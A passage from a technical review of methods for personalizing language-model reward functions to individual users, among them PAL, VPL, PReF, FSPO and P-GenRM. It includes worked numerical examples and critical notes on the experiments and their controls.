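Here m is the number of people and n is the number of answers from each. "Within" measures how much the model's error varies across one person's answers, and "between" measures how much its average error varies across people. More answers from the same people reduce only the first term. If "within" is 0.16 and "between" is 0.04, the expression is 0.020 when 100 people give 100 answers each. When 1,000 people give 10 answers each, the total number of answers is the same, but the expression falls to 0.007.

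In practice, an engineer needs many people and at least several answers from each. With only one answer per person, a model can't learn what people have in common. A single base reward function that scores the two responses in every pair differently could fit all the answers perfectly, by giving each user a large positive or negative weight. Taken literally, the bound implies that asking every person once is best, but this problem doesn't arise there because the same person can come up repeatedly as the sample grows.

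### Other ways to represent a person

#### Ideal points and prototypes

PAL, from Chen and colleagues, learns a few typical ideal points, called *prototypes*, and places each user at a weighted average of them. A neural network then maps users and responses into a common space, where PAL measures the distance between them.

The difference from a weighted sum is smaller than it looks. If f is a response's position and u is the user's, the reward is minus the squared distance:

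−‖f − u‖² = −‖f‖² + 2u · f − ‖u‖²

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels out. This leaves a weighted sum, with the user's position as the weights, plus a term that everyone shares. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their formula.

PAL can find strong disagreements between people when they exist. Chen and colleagues added color filters to Pick-a-Pic images and simulated two groups who preferred different filters. When every test pair involved the filters, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single shared preference. But PAL found almost no disagreement in real choices between Reddit summaries, where its accuracy for workers in the training data was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

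#### An encoder

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL), in which a neural network called an *encoder* summarizes a user's comparisons as a list of numbers. A second network takes this list and a response and outputs a reward. This network can combine the two inputs in any way, so rewards needn't be weighted sums. Training adds random noise to the list so that similar lists give similar rewards. The same encoder summarizes a new user's comparisons without being fitted to that user.

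This flexibility hasn't clearly led to better results. Barreto and colleagues imitated VPL's original test as closely as they could, and their weighted sum scored 61.61%, while Poddar and colleagues had reported 61.49% for VPL. In the PReF paper's comparison on simulated users, VPL did about as well as PReF after five answers but improved little after that.

| Answers from each new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
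|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The paper calls these figures ROC AUC in the text but win rates in the table's caption, so comparing them with one another is safer than comparing them with other results. Bose and colleagues also found that VPL's summaries of a person hardly changed as the person gave more answers.

#### A distribution instead of a point

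Two people can have the same estimated weights even if one has given three answers and the other 30. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* uses variational reward factorization (VRF), which represents each user as a normal distribution that is wider when the model is less certain.

An encoder turns each comparison into a position with a spread, then combines the positions, giving more weight to the precise ones. Suppose one of Ruth's answers puts her at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and another puts her at 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The second has a quarter of the precision, so the combined estimate is (0 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 1.25, or 0.6. Each base reward function also has a position and a spread in the same space, and the functions that best match Ruth's distribution get the largest weights.

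VRF also makes weaker predictions when a user's base reward functions disagree. If m is the weighted average of the gaps they give and v is their weighted variance, the model uses a gap of

m / √(1 + πv/8)

If Ruth's weight is split equally between two base reward functions that give gaps of 3 and −1, then m is 1 and v is 4. The model uses a gap of 0.62 instead of 1, so it predicts her choice with 65% probability instead of 73%. The correction is the same whether Ruth's taste is uncertain or is settled and lies between two base reward functions.

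For new users in the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, VRF reached 95.1% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for a pooled model. The gains were much smaller on human data: VRF scored 62.4% against 60.4% on the summaries, and 61.6% against 60.2% on PRISM. Replacing the corrected formula with ordinary Bradley–Terry reduced overall accuracy on PRISM to 58.2%, below that of the pooled model. With so little data per person, modeling individuals can reduce accuracy unless the method also limits how heavily it relies on its estimates.

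#### A graph of users and responses

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) connects people through the responses they have judged. Its graph has a point for every user and every response, with a positive link if the user chose the response and a negative link if they rejected it. Each point has a list of numbers, which the software repeatedly updates using the lists of neighboring points. One person's choices can therefore affect the estimate for someone who has never judged the same response. For example, Omar's choices can affect Ruth's estimate if each of them has judged a response that Mina also judged. A language model then uses each person's list to score new text.

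The experiments used 10,000 simulated users. In the version with two groups, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, each user judged an average of eight pairs from a set of 25,993, so each pair received only about three judgments. CoPL predicted choices better than the earlier personalized methods tested. But members of each group had identical priorities, which made it safer than usual to predict a user's choices from the judgments of similar users. Real people who agree on a few responses may disagree on others.

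#### Experts for different kinds of prompt

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, study models in which a *router* weights several reward functions, called *experts*, based on the prompt. The training data don't need to identify users. After training, an engineer personalizes the model by adjusting the router to fit one person's choices.

Ordinary training produced experts that behaved similarly, and the router used them almost equally. Wang and colleagues added three terms to the training objective. The first rewards sending each prompt mainly to one expert, the second rewards using all the experts about equally overall, and the third penalizes correlation between the experts' reward gaps.

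They trained five experts on questions about academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics without telling the model each question's topic. For each expert, they took the 50 questions that the router assigned to it most strongly and checked how many belonged to the expert's main topic. On average, 84.8% did, compared with 60.8% with ordinary training. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, slightly below the 70.7% of a single reward function.

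The clearer experts were easier to recombine. On another dataset, adjusting the router with 50 examples of a new preference improved performance by 25.8 points with these experts and 9.6 points with the ordinary ones. Each gain is measured from that model's own starting point, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the sparse model's final lead. The clearer experts also specialize in topics, whereas Ruth's preference for brevity may apply to both cooking and medicine.

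### When users are too alike

Base reward functions can only reflect differences among the people in the data. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, preprint, May 2026) gives a theorem about how much those people have to differ.

In Kang's setting, a fixed group of users returns repeatedly. In each round, the system favors the responses it predicts the user will like, records the user's choice and refits the model. Its *regret* is the reward users lose when the response it ranks first isn't their favorite. The theorem shows that total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, if users' weights vary along every direction in which an error in the base reward functions could change someone's best response. Otherwise, regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

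Suppose the two base reward functions are brevity and warmth. Ruth's weights are now (1, 1) and Omar's are (−1, −1). They want opposite things, but both care only about the sum of brevity and warmth. Answer A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and answer B scores 0 for brevity and 2 for warmth. A model that swaps the two answers' scores will still predict Ruth's and Omar's choices correctly, because the sum is 2 for both answers.

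If Mina joins with weights of (1, −1), her true reward is 2 for A and −2 for B, but the mistaken model would recommend B. The model can learn to distinguish brevity from warmth only from people who, like Mina, trade one against the other.

Kang proves that the condition holds if the users' weights span every direction. With two base reward functions, one can check this by averaging the square of each weight across users, multiplying the two averages, and subtracting the square of the average product of the two weights. If the result is above 0, the weights span both directions. For Ruth and Omar the result is 1 × 1 − 1² = 0, so their weights lie along a single line. With Mina included it is 1 × 1 − (1/3)² = 8/9, so the three users' weights span both directions.

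The negative half of the theorem seems weaker than it first appears. If Ruth and Omar are the only users, confusing brevity with warmth doesn't harm them. Kang also assumes that every user's favorite response beats the next best by a minimum margin, and that the possible models form a closed and bounded set. Under these assumptions, a model whose rewards are nearly right for every current user also picks the right favorites, so the diversity condition apparently can't fail. Kang's matching result for a fixed dataset doesn't require the condition. The example still shows a danger for new users, whose tastes may depend on distinctions that earlier users never revealed.

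Kang's simulation had ten diverse users, ten base reward functions and 400,000 rounds. Total regret soon leveled off, as the positive half of the theorem predicts.

### How many base reward functions to use

A model with too few base reward functions misses real differences between people, but adding more means each person has to answer more questions before the engineer can estimate their weights. In the PReF experiments on the synthetic PRISM judgments, with 40 answers from each new user, results improved little beyond six functions. The strengths of the patterns in the SVD also leveled off at about six, so an engineer could use them to choose the number of functions before training. But GPT-4o made those judgments, so six may partly reflect how many distinctions GPT-4o draws between profiles.

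Different numbers of shared components worked well in other experiments. Barreto and colleagues simulated users with 13 independent likes and dislikes. When the model learned at least 32 features, its accuracy hardly fell as users became more diverse. Bose and colleagues chose a number between 2 and 50 for each dataset by testing on held-out data. In PAL's simulations, accuracy rose as the number of prototypes approached the true number of groups, but extra prototypes could reduce it when each user had given few answers.

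Even six components may be too many for someone who answers a dozen questions. If Ruth's answers are 80% consistent and every combination of likes and dislikes is equally common, it takes at least 22 answers just to learn whether she likes or dislikes what each component measures. An engineer should therefore choose the number of components by testing on new people, using as many comparisons per person as real users will make, since the best number for 40 answers may be too large for 12.

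## Learning a new person's weights from a few answers

Once an engineer has learned the base reward functions from other people's comparisons, they only need to find a new user's weights. This is a logistic regression with so few unknowns that an ordinary computer can solve it almost instantly.

Omar will have made only a few comparisons, so the regression needs a penalty on large weights. PReF, the method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, chooses the weights λ that maximize

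sum over his comparisons of log σ(λ · Δ) − (β/2) × ‖λ‖²

Here Δ is the chosen response's base rewards minus the rejected response's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The paper has a plus sign before the penalty, which must be a mistake, because the best weights would then be infinite. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on each weight, centered on 0 with variance 1/β.

### An example with two features

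Suppose there are two base reward functions, detail and formality, the penalty β is 1, and Omar has made three choices.

| Omar's choice | Difference in detail | Difference in formality |
|---|---|---|
| The more detailed of two equally formal answers | 1 | 0 |
| The less formal of two equally detailed answers | 0 | −1 |
| An answer that is both more detailed and more formal | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty there would be no finite estimate, because weights of 2 for detail and −1 for formality fit all three choices. With the penalty, each weight settles where the pushes from the choices balance the pull toward 0. If a is the weight for detail and b the weight for formality, this happens when

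a = (1 − σ(a)) + (1 − σ(a + b))

b = −σ(b) + (1 − σ(a + b))

The solution is a = 0.69 and b = −0.11. Omar's choices are consistent about detail but conflict about formality. The formality weight is slightly negative because his liking for detail already explains part of the third choice.

To see how uncertain these weights are, the engineer adds up the information from the prior and from each choice, where p is the predicted probability of that choice:

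H = β × I + sum of p(1 − p) × ΔΔᵀ

For Omar, H and its inverse are approximately

H = [1.45, 0.23; 0.23, 1.48]

H⁻¹ = [0.71, −0.11; −0.11, 0.69]

The diagonal of H⁻¹ gives the approximate variance of each weight. The standard deviations are 0.84 for detail and 0.83 for formality, down from 1 before Omar answered any questions. A 95% range for the detail weight runs from about −1.0 to 2.3, so three answers aren't enough to tell whether he likes detail.

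The negative numbers off the diagonal come from the third choice, which says something about the sum of the two weights but nothing about their difference. A good next question should therefore set the features against each other. The variance of the predicted reward gap for any pair is ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ, which gives these standard deviations:

| Possible next pair | Estimated gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
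| Detailed or brief, equally formal | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Formal or informal, equally detailed | −0.11 | 0.83 |
| Detailed and formal, or brief and informal | 0.58 | 1.09 |
| Detailed and informal, or brief and formal | 0.81 | 1.27 |

The last pair is the most uncertain. If Omar picks the detailed, informal answer, his weights become 0.88 and −0.30. If he picks the brief, formal one, both weights become 0.29.

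### Choosing the next question

To choose its questions, PReF measures how far each candidate pair's predicted gap could be from the current estimate under any weights that are still plausible. The paper shows that this distance is proportional to √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ), the standard deviation in the table above, so the engineer can rank pairs without checking every possible set of weights.

If all differences have the same length, the most uncertain one points along the leading eigenvector of H⁻¹. For Omar, that is about (0.73, −0.69), which means more detail and less formality. The paper proposes generating a pair of responses, one with base rewards equal to half of this vector and the other with base rewards equal to minus half. The first pair is random.

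In tests on simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Some of this reduction may come simply from larger differences between the two responses in each question, since doubling that difference can help as much as collecting four times as many answers.

Choosing questions well made much less difference in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their method, CAPE, asks users directly to rate how much they want something, such as a conversational tone, from 1 to 5. It has learned from earlier users which preferences go together, so someone who rejects a conversational tone might next get a question about formal definitions, while someone who wants one might get a question about humor.

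After five such questions to users who were also simulated, CAPE's responses came 77–87% of the way from generic ones to those written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Responses based on the average user's preferences, with no questions asked, came 72–82% of the way. Without the learned links between preferences, CAPE did hardly any better than this baseline. Choosing the questions adaptively required only about one-sixth fewer questions than choosing them at random, possibly because even a random question about a criterion addresses a particular preference, whereas two random responses may barely differ.

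#### When the best question is a bad one to answer

The pair that tells an engineer most about Omar may be unpleasant for him to judge. He likes detail, and he might find it easy to choose between a detailed, informal answer and a brief, formal one if he dislikes formality. But if he also likes formality, he has to give up one or the other, and he may waver. If he follows his preference 65% of the time on such questions instead of 80%, the most that one choice can reveal falls from 0.28 bit to 0.07 bit, and the question loses most of its advantage.

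A response written to score high on one learned base reward function and low on another may be unlike anything Omar would want, so his reaction to it may be a poor guide to his preferences among ordinary answers. It is safer to generate several natural responses to a prompt he typed and show him the most informative pair.

PReF's rule also ignores how predictable the answer is. A common alternative, often called entropy selection, picks the pair whose outcome is closest to 50–50. For Omar, that would be the formal and informal answers, with a gap of −0.11. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with five others on simulated rankings of 5 to 25 items. Entropy selection did best at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, a rule designed to separate the items' estimated scores recovered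 the order better, apparently because entropy selection kept choosing pairs whose outcomes were mostly chance.

That study estimated a separate score for each item instead of one person's weights, so its ranking of the rules may not carry over. A more general problem is that efficient rules leave some pairs untried. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, entropy selection had tried only 49% of the possible pairs. Choosing one pair in five at random raised this to 72% and hardly changed the accuracy of the ranking. For Omar, a few random questions would do little harm and could reveal a taste that the chosen questions had missed.

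### How well PReF adapts

The researchers tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts, each with two responses, and could pick one response or neither. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and used the answers to estimate the volunteer's weights. To test the estimate, the volunteer then compared an ordinary GPT-4o response with a personalized one on 15 randomly chosen prompts. The volunteers didn't know about the switch from estimation to testing.

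The researchers couldn't train GPT-4o because its weights weren't available, so they had it revise its own response in many ways, such as "formal and concise", and showed each participant the revision that their personal reward function scored highest. These revisions had a win rate of 67% over the ordinary responses (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%), counting "neither" as a tie. In their histogram of individual results, the researchers give the number of participants as 25 instead of 28 and don't explain the difference.

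This result is encouraging, especially because the base reward functions came from simulated users. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be with 420 independent comparisons, which suggests that the benefit varied a lot from person to person. The histogram shows the same variation, with some participants choosing the personalized response almost every time and others close to indifferent.

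But we can't tell from the study how much of the 67% came from personalization. Most people may prefer a revised response to a first draft, or prefer friendlier answers. A better control would be a revision chosen with another volunteer's weights or with a pooled reward model. When Kirk and colleagues included a pooled model in their blind test of PRISM participants, the personal model's advantage over it was small.

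PReF's comparison with written instructions has a similar problem. Each PRISM participant had written a system prompt, a standing instruction to the chatbot about how to behave. Responses that followed these prompts had a win rate of 61.9% over non-personalized ones, while PReF reached 76.7% after five answers and 80.2% after ten. But GPT-4o played the participants when giving those answers and also judged the results, so PReF could learn GPT-4o's own tendencies as well as the participants' tastes. A pooled reward model was only about 10% behind PReF on this data, so it probably beat the written prompts too, which would mean that part of PReF's lead over them did not come from personalization.

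In the comparison with VPL and PAL on simulated users, PReF was one point behind VPL after five answers, well within the margin of error, and took the lead only with more answers. It gained six points between five and ten answers, but only two more between ten and twenty.

### Starting somewhere better than zero

PReF's penalty pulls a new user's weights toward 0, the weights of someone indifferent to everything, which is a poor guess for most people. If nearly everybody likes clear answers, Omar probably does too, and he shouldn't have to use his first comparisons to show it.

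#### A learned starting point

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, learn the starting weights from earlier users. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, practices on people whose answers are already known:

1. Take a few users and set aside 10% of each one's comparisons.
2. Begin with the shared starting weights and adjust them to each user with one gradient step on that 10%.
3. Test the adjusted weights on the user's other comparisons.
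4. Change the starting weights and the base reward functions so that the adjusted weights would have done better on this test.

After many rounds, a single step from the starting weights tends to work well. A new person's weights come from taking one such step using that person's comparisons.

Suppose the starting weights are 0.4 for both detail and formality, because earlier users liked both. One step of size 0.5 on Omar's three choices changes his weights to 0.76 for detail and 0.26 for formality. The penalized regression, which started from 0, gave him a slightly negative weight for formality. Here the weight stays positive because his conflicting answers lower it by less than the 0.4 it started with.

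The table gives held-out accuracy for new users. All the methods build on the same existing reward model. "Reddit" is the summarization data, which has 50 comparisons from each new user and either 100 or 150 from each training user.

| Data | Pooled | LoRe | Meta Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Reddit, 100 per training user | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| Reddit, 150 per training user | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

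Meta Reward Modeling reached 65.2% accuracy on PRISM, but it used a newer underlying reward model than the pooled model did. When both use the same underlying reward model, the gain on PRISM is 0.7 points. When Cai and colleagues removed the learned starting point and trained each user's weights separately, accuracy fell to 63.1%, below the pooled model's.

They also gave more weight during training to the half of users whose choices were hardest to predict. This raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users from 37.2% to 37.9%. These figures could be below 50% largely by chance, because each user's test is short. If every user had ten test comparisons and the model were right 65% of the time for each of them, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

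#### A prior over the weights

A Bayesian method keeps track of every plausible set of weights instead of settling on one. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use reward functions that they defined in advance, such as standard measures of a summary's quality, so they need no data from other users. The weights w are positive and sum to one. Their prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for such weights, which here gives every reward function the same expected weight. The chance that a user prefers A is

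P(A preferred) = σ(w · d / τ)

where d is the difference between the two responses' scores, rescaled so that the largest entry has size 1. The *temperature* τ measures how erratic the user is. If w · d is 0.5, a user with a temperature of 0.25 picks A 88% of the time, and one with a temperature of 1 picks it 62% of the time. The model needs τ because weights that sum to one can't grow to represent a very consistent person.

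Software then draws many combinations of weights and temperature in proportion to how well they fit both the prior and the user's choices. Shen and colleagues average the sampled weights and use the averages to blend the parameters of several language models, each trained on one reward function, into a personal model for the user.

The experiments covered radiology summaries, image captions and short stories, with language models simulating the users and judging the results. After 100 answers, the personal blends beat an equal blend of the same models in 91.7%, 77.1% and 64.3% of decided comparisons, respectively. Ten answers already gave some improvement on all three tasks. The only human annotator was one of the authors, who judged according to two assigned roles.

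Blends based on plain maximum likelihood produced better responses than the Bayesian ones, winning 72%, 55% and 57% of decided comparisons after 100 answers. One likely reason is that averaging over all plausible weights keeps the Bayesian blend close to an equal mixture, while maximum likelihood moves the blend further toward what the user likes, even if it gets the exact weights wrong. However, the Bayesian weights varied less from one sample of answers to another.

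In simulations that matched the model's assumptions, the method's 90% uncertainty intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after ten answers and 89.2% after 25. But intervals based on the prior alone did about as well and were about as wide, so the answers had hardly narrowed the intervals.

#### Asking a language model for the prior

When a product has no earlier users, a language model can guess what people will want. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a model to state trade-offs in familiar units, such as how much a traveler would pay to save an hour, and converted the replies into starting weights. On seven datasets of choices between options such as trains, cars and beers, these weights raised accuracy before a user's first choice by 5 to 40 percentage points over a prior centered on 0.

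The benefit of the language model's prior fades quickly as real data arrive. By one measure of predictive accuracy, the prior was as useful as surveying 6 to 40 users. Describing the particular user added little on most datasets, so the model mainly supplied knowledge of what people in general want. It was also overconfident, and the researchers had to widen its stated ranges by a factor of about 16 to make them usable. None of these datasets involved chatbot answers, for which trade-offs are harder to state in money or hours.

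### When to stop asking

It makes sense to stop asking Omar questions when another answer is unlikely to change what he gets. In the example, either answer to the next question leaves his weight for detail positive, at 0.88 or 0.29. If the product can only change how detailed its responses are, the question isn't worth asking. But his weight for formality would become either −0.30 or 0.29, so the question is worth asking if the product can also change its tone.

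A simpler rule looks at how much uncertainty remains. Shen and colleagues divide the weights' average standard deviation after the answers by the average before them. For Omar this ratio is 0.84. In their experiments, users with lower ratios tended to have higher win rates, although the link was weak for stories. Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a measure that compares uncertainty with the spread of the estimated scores:

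reliability = 1 − (average variance of the scores) / (variance of the estimated scores)

Reliability is close to 1 when the scores are well separated and negative when uncertainty outweighs the differences between them. For the four combinations of detailed or brief with formal or informal, the reliability of Omar's scores is about −1.8, so it is too early to stop asking questions.

Uncertainty falls slowly after the first few answers. Even if every pair differs by 1 in both detail and formality, the standard deviation of each of Omar's weights can't fall below 1/√(1 + n/4) after n answers. At best, then, 12 answers halve the initial uncertainty from 1 to 0.50, and halving it again to 0.25 takes at least 48 more. Few products could justify asking for all 60. PReF's small gain between 10 and 20 answers fits this pattern.

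Low uncertainty doesn't guarantee good predictions. The matrix H depends on which pairs Omar has seen and how predictable his choices should be, but not directly on whether the predictions were right. If he cares about something that no base reward function captures, such as humor, the calculated uncertainty will keep shrinking while the model keeps getting his choices wrong. Random questions can reveal this, but one user answers too few of them for a reliable result. It is better to ask a test group extra questions and measure how many answers people typically need before their personal rewards predict their choices better than the pooled reward does.

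### When tastes change

In the regression, an answer from last year counts as much as one from this morning. To give recent answers more influence, an engineer can multiply each comparison's term in the log-likelihood by a factor that shrinks with age. If the factor halves every 30 days and Omar makes one comparison a day, his estimate is based on the equivalent of at most about 44 new answers. With a shorter half-life, the weights adjust faster when his preferences change, but they are noisier.

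If Omar returns after a long absence, the engineer can start from his old weights and increase their variances. Omar's new answers will then count for more, and the engineer can again use PReF's rule to find questions worth asking. Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to strengths that drift smoothly over time, and the same idea could apply to user weights.

A single surprising answer is poor evidence that Omar's taste has changed. If the model normally predicts 80% of his choices correctly, it will get about one in five wrong even when his taste is stable. Four wrong predictions in a particular set of five would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, though someone who checks every run of five will eventually see it. Asking Omar to repeat a few of his old comparisons is a more direct test.

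None of these experiments followed people whose tastes changed, and the CAPE paper lists noisy and evolving preferences as untested. Slow drift may not be the main problem, since few of the PRISM participants who returned after two years reported a change in how they want AI to behave. Apparent changes in taste may come from differences between prompts. For example, Omar may want a detailed plan for his insomnia and a two-line recipe for dinner. In that case, discounting his older answers would throw away good data, and the solution is a base reward function that treats the two kinds of question differently.

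## Letting a language model infer preferences from past choices

User weights reduce Omar's choices to a few numbers and lose whatever the base reward functions don't measure. An engineer can instead put Omar's earlier comparisons into a language model's prompt as text and have the model predict his next choice. This is a form of *in-context learning*, which adapts a model through examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters.

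A prompt for Ruth might look like this, although a real one would contain the full text of every response:

> Here are three of Ruth's past choices. When she asked how to improve her sleep quality, she chose one sentence of advice over a page with headings and lists. When she asked what to cook with leftover rice, she chose a single ten-minute recipe over six longer ones. When she asked how to get red wine out of a shirt, she chose three short steps over the same steps with an explanation of the chemistry. She now wants to stop her bicycle chain squeaking. Response A tells her to wipe the chain and oil it. Response B gives the same advice and explains how chains wear out. Describe her preference in one sentence, then predict her choice.

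The model might infer that Ruth wants quick instructions without background, and predict A. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) uses a similar instruction, which asks for one sentence explaining a user's choice without specific details from the prompt or responses. Leaving out the details lets the description apply to new questions, but can also make it too broad. Ruth's choices fit "she likes short answers" and "she likes short answers to household questions" equally well, and the two could lead to different predictions when she asks about a mortgage.

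The text also contains more information than the choices. Each choice provides at most one bit, but the questions Ruth typed show that she sleeps badly and cooks for herself.

### FSPO: practicing on synthetic users

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, trained a language model specifically to adapt to a few choices. FSPO, short for few-shot preference optimization, treats each user as a separate learning task, as Meta Reward Modeling does. But after training, it doesn't fit any weights to a new user, and only the prompt changes. Training repeats four steps:

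1. Pick a user and sample a few of their comparisons, such as four or eight.
2. Put these in the prompt, followed by the question from another of that user's comparisons.
3. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write the response the user chose, relative to the one they rejected.
4. Move on to another user, and draw a new sample whenever a user comes up again.

The model doesn't output a reward directly. Its reward for a response is

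r = β × log(probability after this training / probability before it)

where β is a constant. FSPO's preferred training objective penalizes the squared distance from a fixed target, which works out to a reward gap of 1/2, so unanimous choices don't push the gap toward infinity as they can with the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

The model can optionally write a description of the user before it writes the response. Training favors descriptions close to the true one, which the researchers know because they invented the users.

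#### What makes synthetic preferences transfer

Few public datasets contain enough choices from each person, so Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic choices. Their main dataset has 1,500 invented users of different ages, genders and regions, and a language model chose between responses on each user's behalf. The researchers argue that such data must be diverse and consistent to be useful for real people.

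A model asked the same question repeatedly tends to give much the same answer. To get responses that differ in substance, the researchers had the model list several viewpoints first and write a response from each, and they used several models. The average similarity between responses fell from 0.94 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Each user's choices must also be consistent. If a description doesn't mention diet, the labeling model may choose a vegan cake for the user in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When a description left a choice open, the software picked a response at random and added a detail to the description to justify that choice. The labels' entropy, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 0.64 to 0.13, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. The researchers also discarded labels that changed with the order of the responses, and regenerated data when users disagreed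 too much, so that the model could apply what it learned from one user to another.

These measurements show that the procedures worked as intended, but not that each one is necessary, because the researchers didn't train a model without it and test that model on people.

Simulated users can be poor copies of real ones. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the returning PRISM participants, it reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgments far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. But FSPO only has to train on a range of tastes wide enough to include something like Omar's, so the copies don't need to be accurate.

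#### The test with real people

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people online, evenly split across genders and continents. Each person chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and these choices went into FSPO's prompt. The person then compared FSPO's responses with a baseline's on 11 new questions. FSPO's win rate was 68.2% against the original model and 72.3% against a model trained to imitate responses in the synthetic data.

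The researchers matched the responses in length, formatting and number of viewpoints. This rules out some easy explanations for the result but also removes the differences that matter most to Ruth. The questions were mostly requests for recommendations, so the study provides little evidence about technical or political topics.

Like PReF's test with volunteers, the study had no control for general improvement. On synthetic users, a model trained on the same preferences without seeing any individual's choices beat the original model 72.4% of the time. FSPO beat it 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% when it first wrote a description of the user. Some of FSPO's 68.2% win rate with real people may therefore reflect better recommendations for everyone. Nine choices also provide little information about a person. At 80% consistency, they can distinguish only about six equally common types of user.

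FSPO also predicted 82.8% of held-out choices on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on pooled preferences. The 82.8% figure is much higher than most other results on PRISM, and the short appendix that reports it doesn't explain how the researchers separated the test pairs from the pairs in the prompt. If both came from the same set of scored responses, some of the test choices could be deduced from the prompt.

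### Writing a persona from comparisons

A written description of a user, usually called a *persona*, can also help a model predict choices. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, produce one without training on the individual user:

1. A language model guesses which response the user chose and explains why. The software keeps only explanations that led to a correct guess.
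2. It repeats this ten times with different samples of the user's comparisons, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some of the user's other choices.
3. The model writes a persona based on these explanations.
4. With the persona in the prompt, the software searches for the most useful past comparisons to include as examples.

The examples mattered more than the persona. On Chatbot Arena data, a 70-billion-parameter model was 56.7% accurate with no information about the user, 53.7% with the persona alone, and 62.0% with the examples, whether or not the persona was included. A pooled reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons reached 71.5%. Adding the persona raised this to 72.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

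Personas inferred by smaller models may contain little that is specific to the person. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) simulated the preferences of 50 famous people, so they could check the inferred descriptions against what is publicly known. They scored each description's word overlap with a reference description from 0 to 1. Descriptions by a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.23 against the right person's reference and 0.22 against a random person's. GPT-4's scored 0.29 and 0.26.

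In Kirk and colleagues' blind test, participants preferred both the pooled and the personal fine-tuned models to models prompted with information about them. The prompt contained either the participant's demographics or a profile that GPT-4o had written from their answers and past scores.

### P-GenRM: a profile and a scoring guide for each question

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write a new profile for every question. The model reads three of the user's past choices, describes what the user probably wants in this situation, lists weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. When one person asked for music, the model gave helpfulness 30 points out of 100 and factual accuracy 20. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, it gave 15 points to philosophical openness. Changing the criteria with each question could help with Omar, who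 wants a detailed plan for his insomnia but a two-line recipe. The points are less precise than they look, because three choices can't determine half a dozen weights. Most of the weights must come from the model's existing assumptions about people.

Training has three stages. The model first imitates a stronger model's analyses that led to correct predictions. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for scoring the chosen response higher and for covering preferences that the user stated or that another model inferred. The last stage adds increasingly difficult pairs.

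P-GenRM can also use extra computation when it makes a prediction. It writes several analyses for the same user and averages their scores, which reduces the effect of one bad guess. To use information from similar users as well, the researchers grouped the profiles into 50 clusters and represented each by a typical profile, or *user prototype*. For a new user, P-GenRM finds the nearest prototype, picks the most similar people around it, and scores the responses as each of them might. It then adds the average score from these similar users to the average from the user's own analyses to get the final score.

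The table gives accuracy for methods built on the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe's text | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one analysis | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 32 analyses | 75.6% | 67.7% |
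| P-GenRM, 16 analyses and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

With one analysis, P-GenRM beat the best earlier method by 2.9 points on Chatbot Arena, which is close to the combined standard error, and by a more convincing 2.0 points on PRISM. The extra computation added about three points. Adding similar users was only slightly more accurate than running 32 analyses of the user's own choices, but it reduced the number of analyses needed to 24. Using 16 similar users instead of eight lowered accuracy to 72.6% on Chatbot Arena and 64.6% on PRISM, perhaps because the additional people were less similar.

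These figures aren't comparable with earlier results on the same datasets because Ryan and colleagues, who built the benchmark, kept only pairs on which five language models disagreed. An unpersonalized language model is bound to do badly on such pairs, so the pooled reward model is the fairer baseline.

### Asking people to explain themselves

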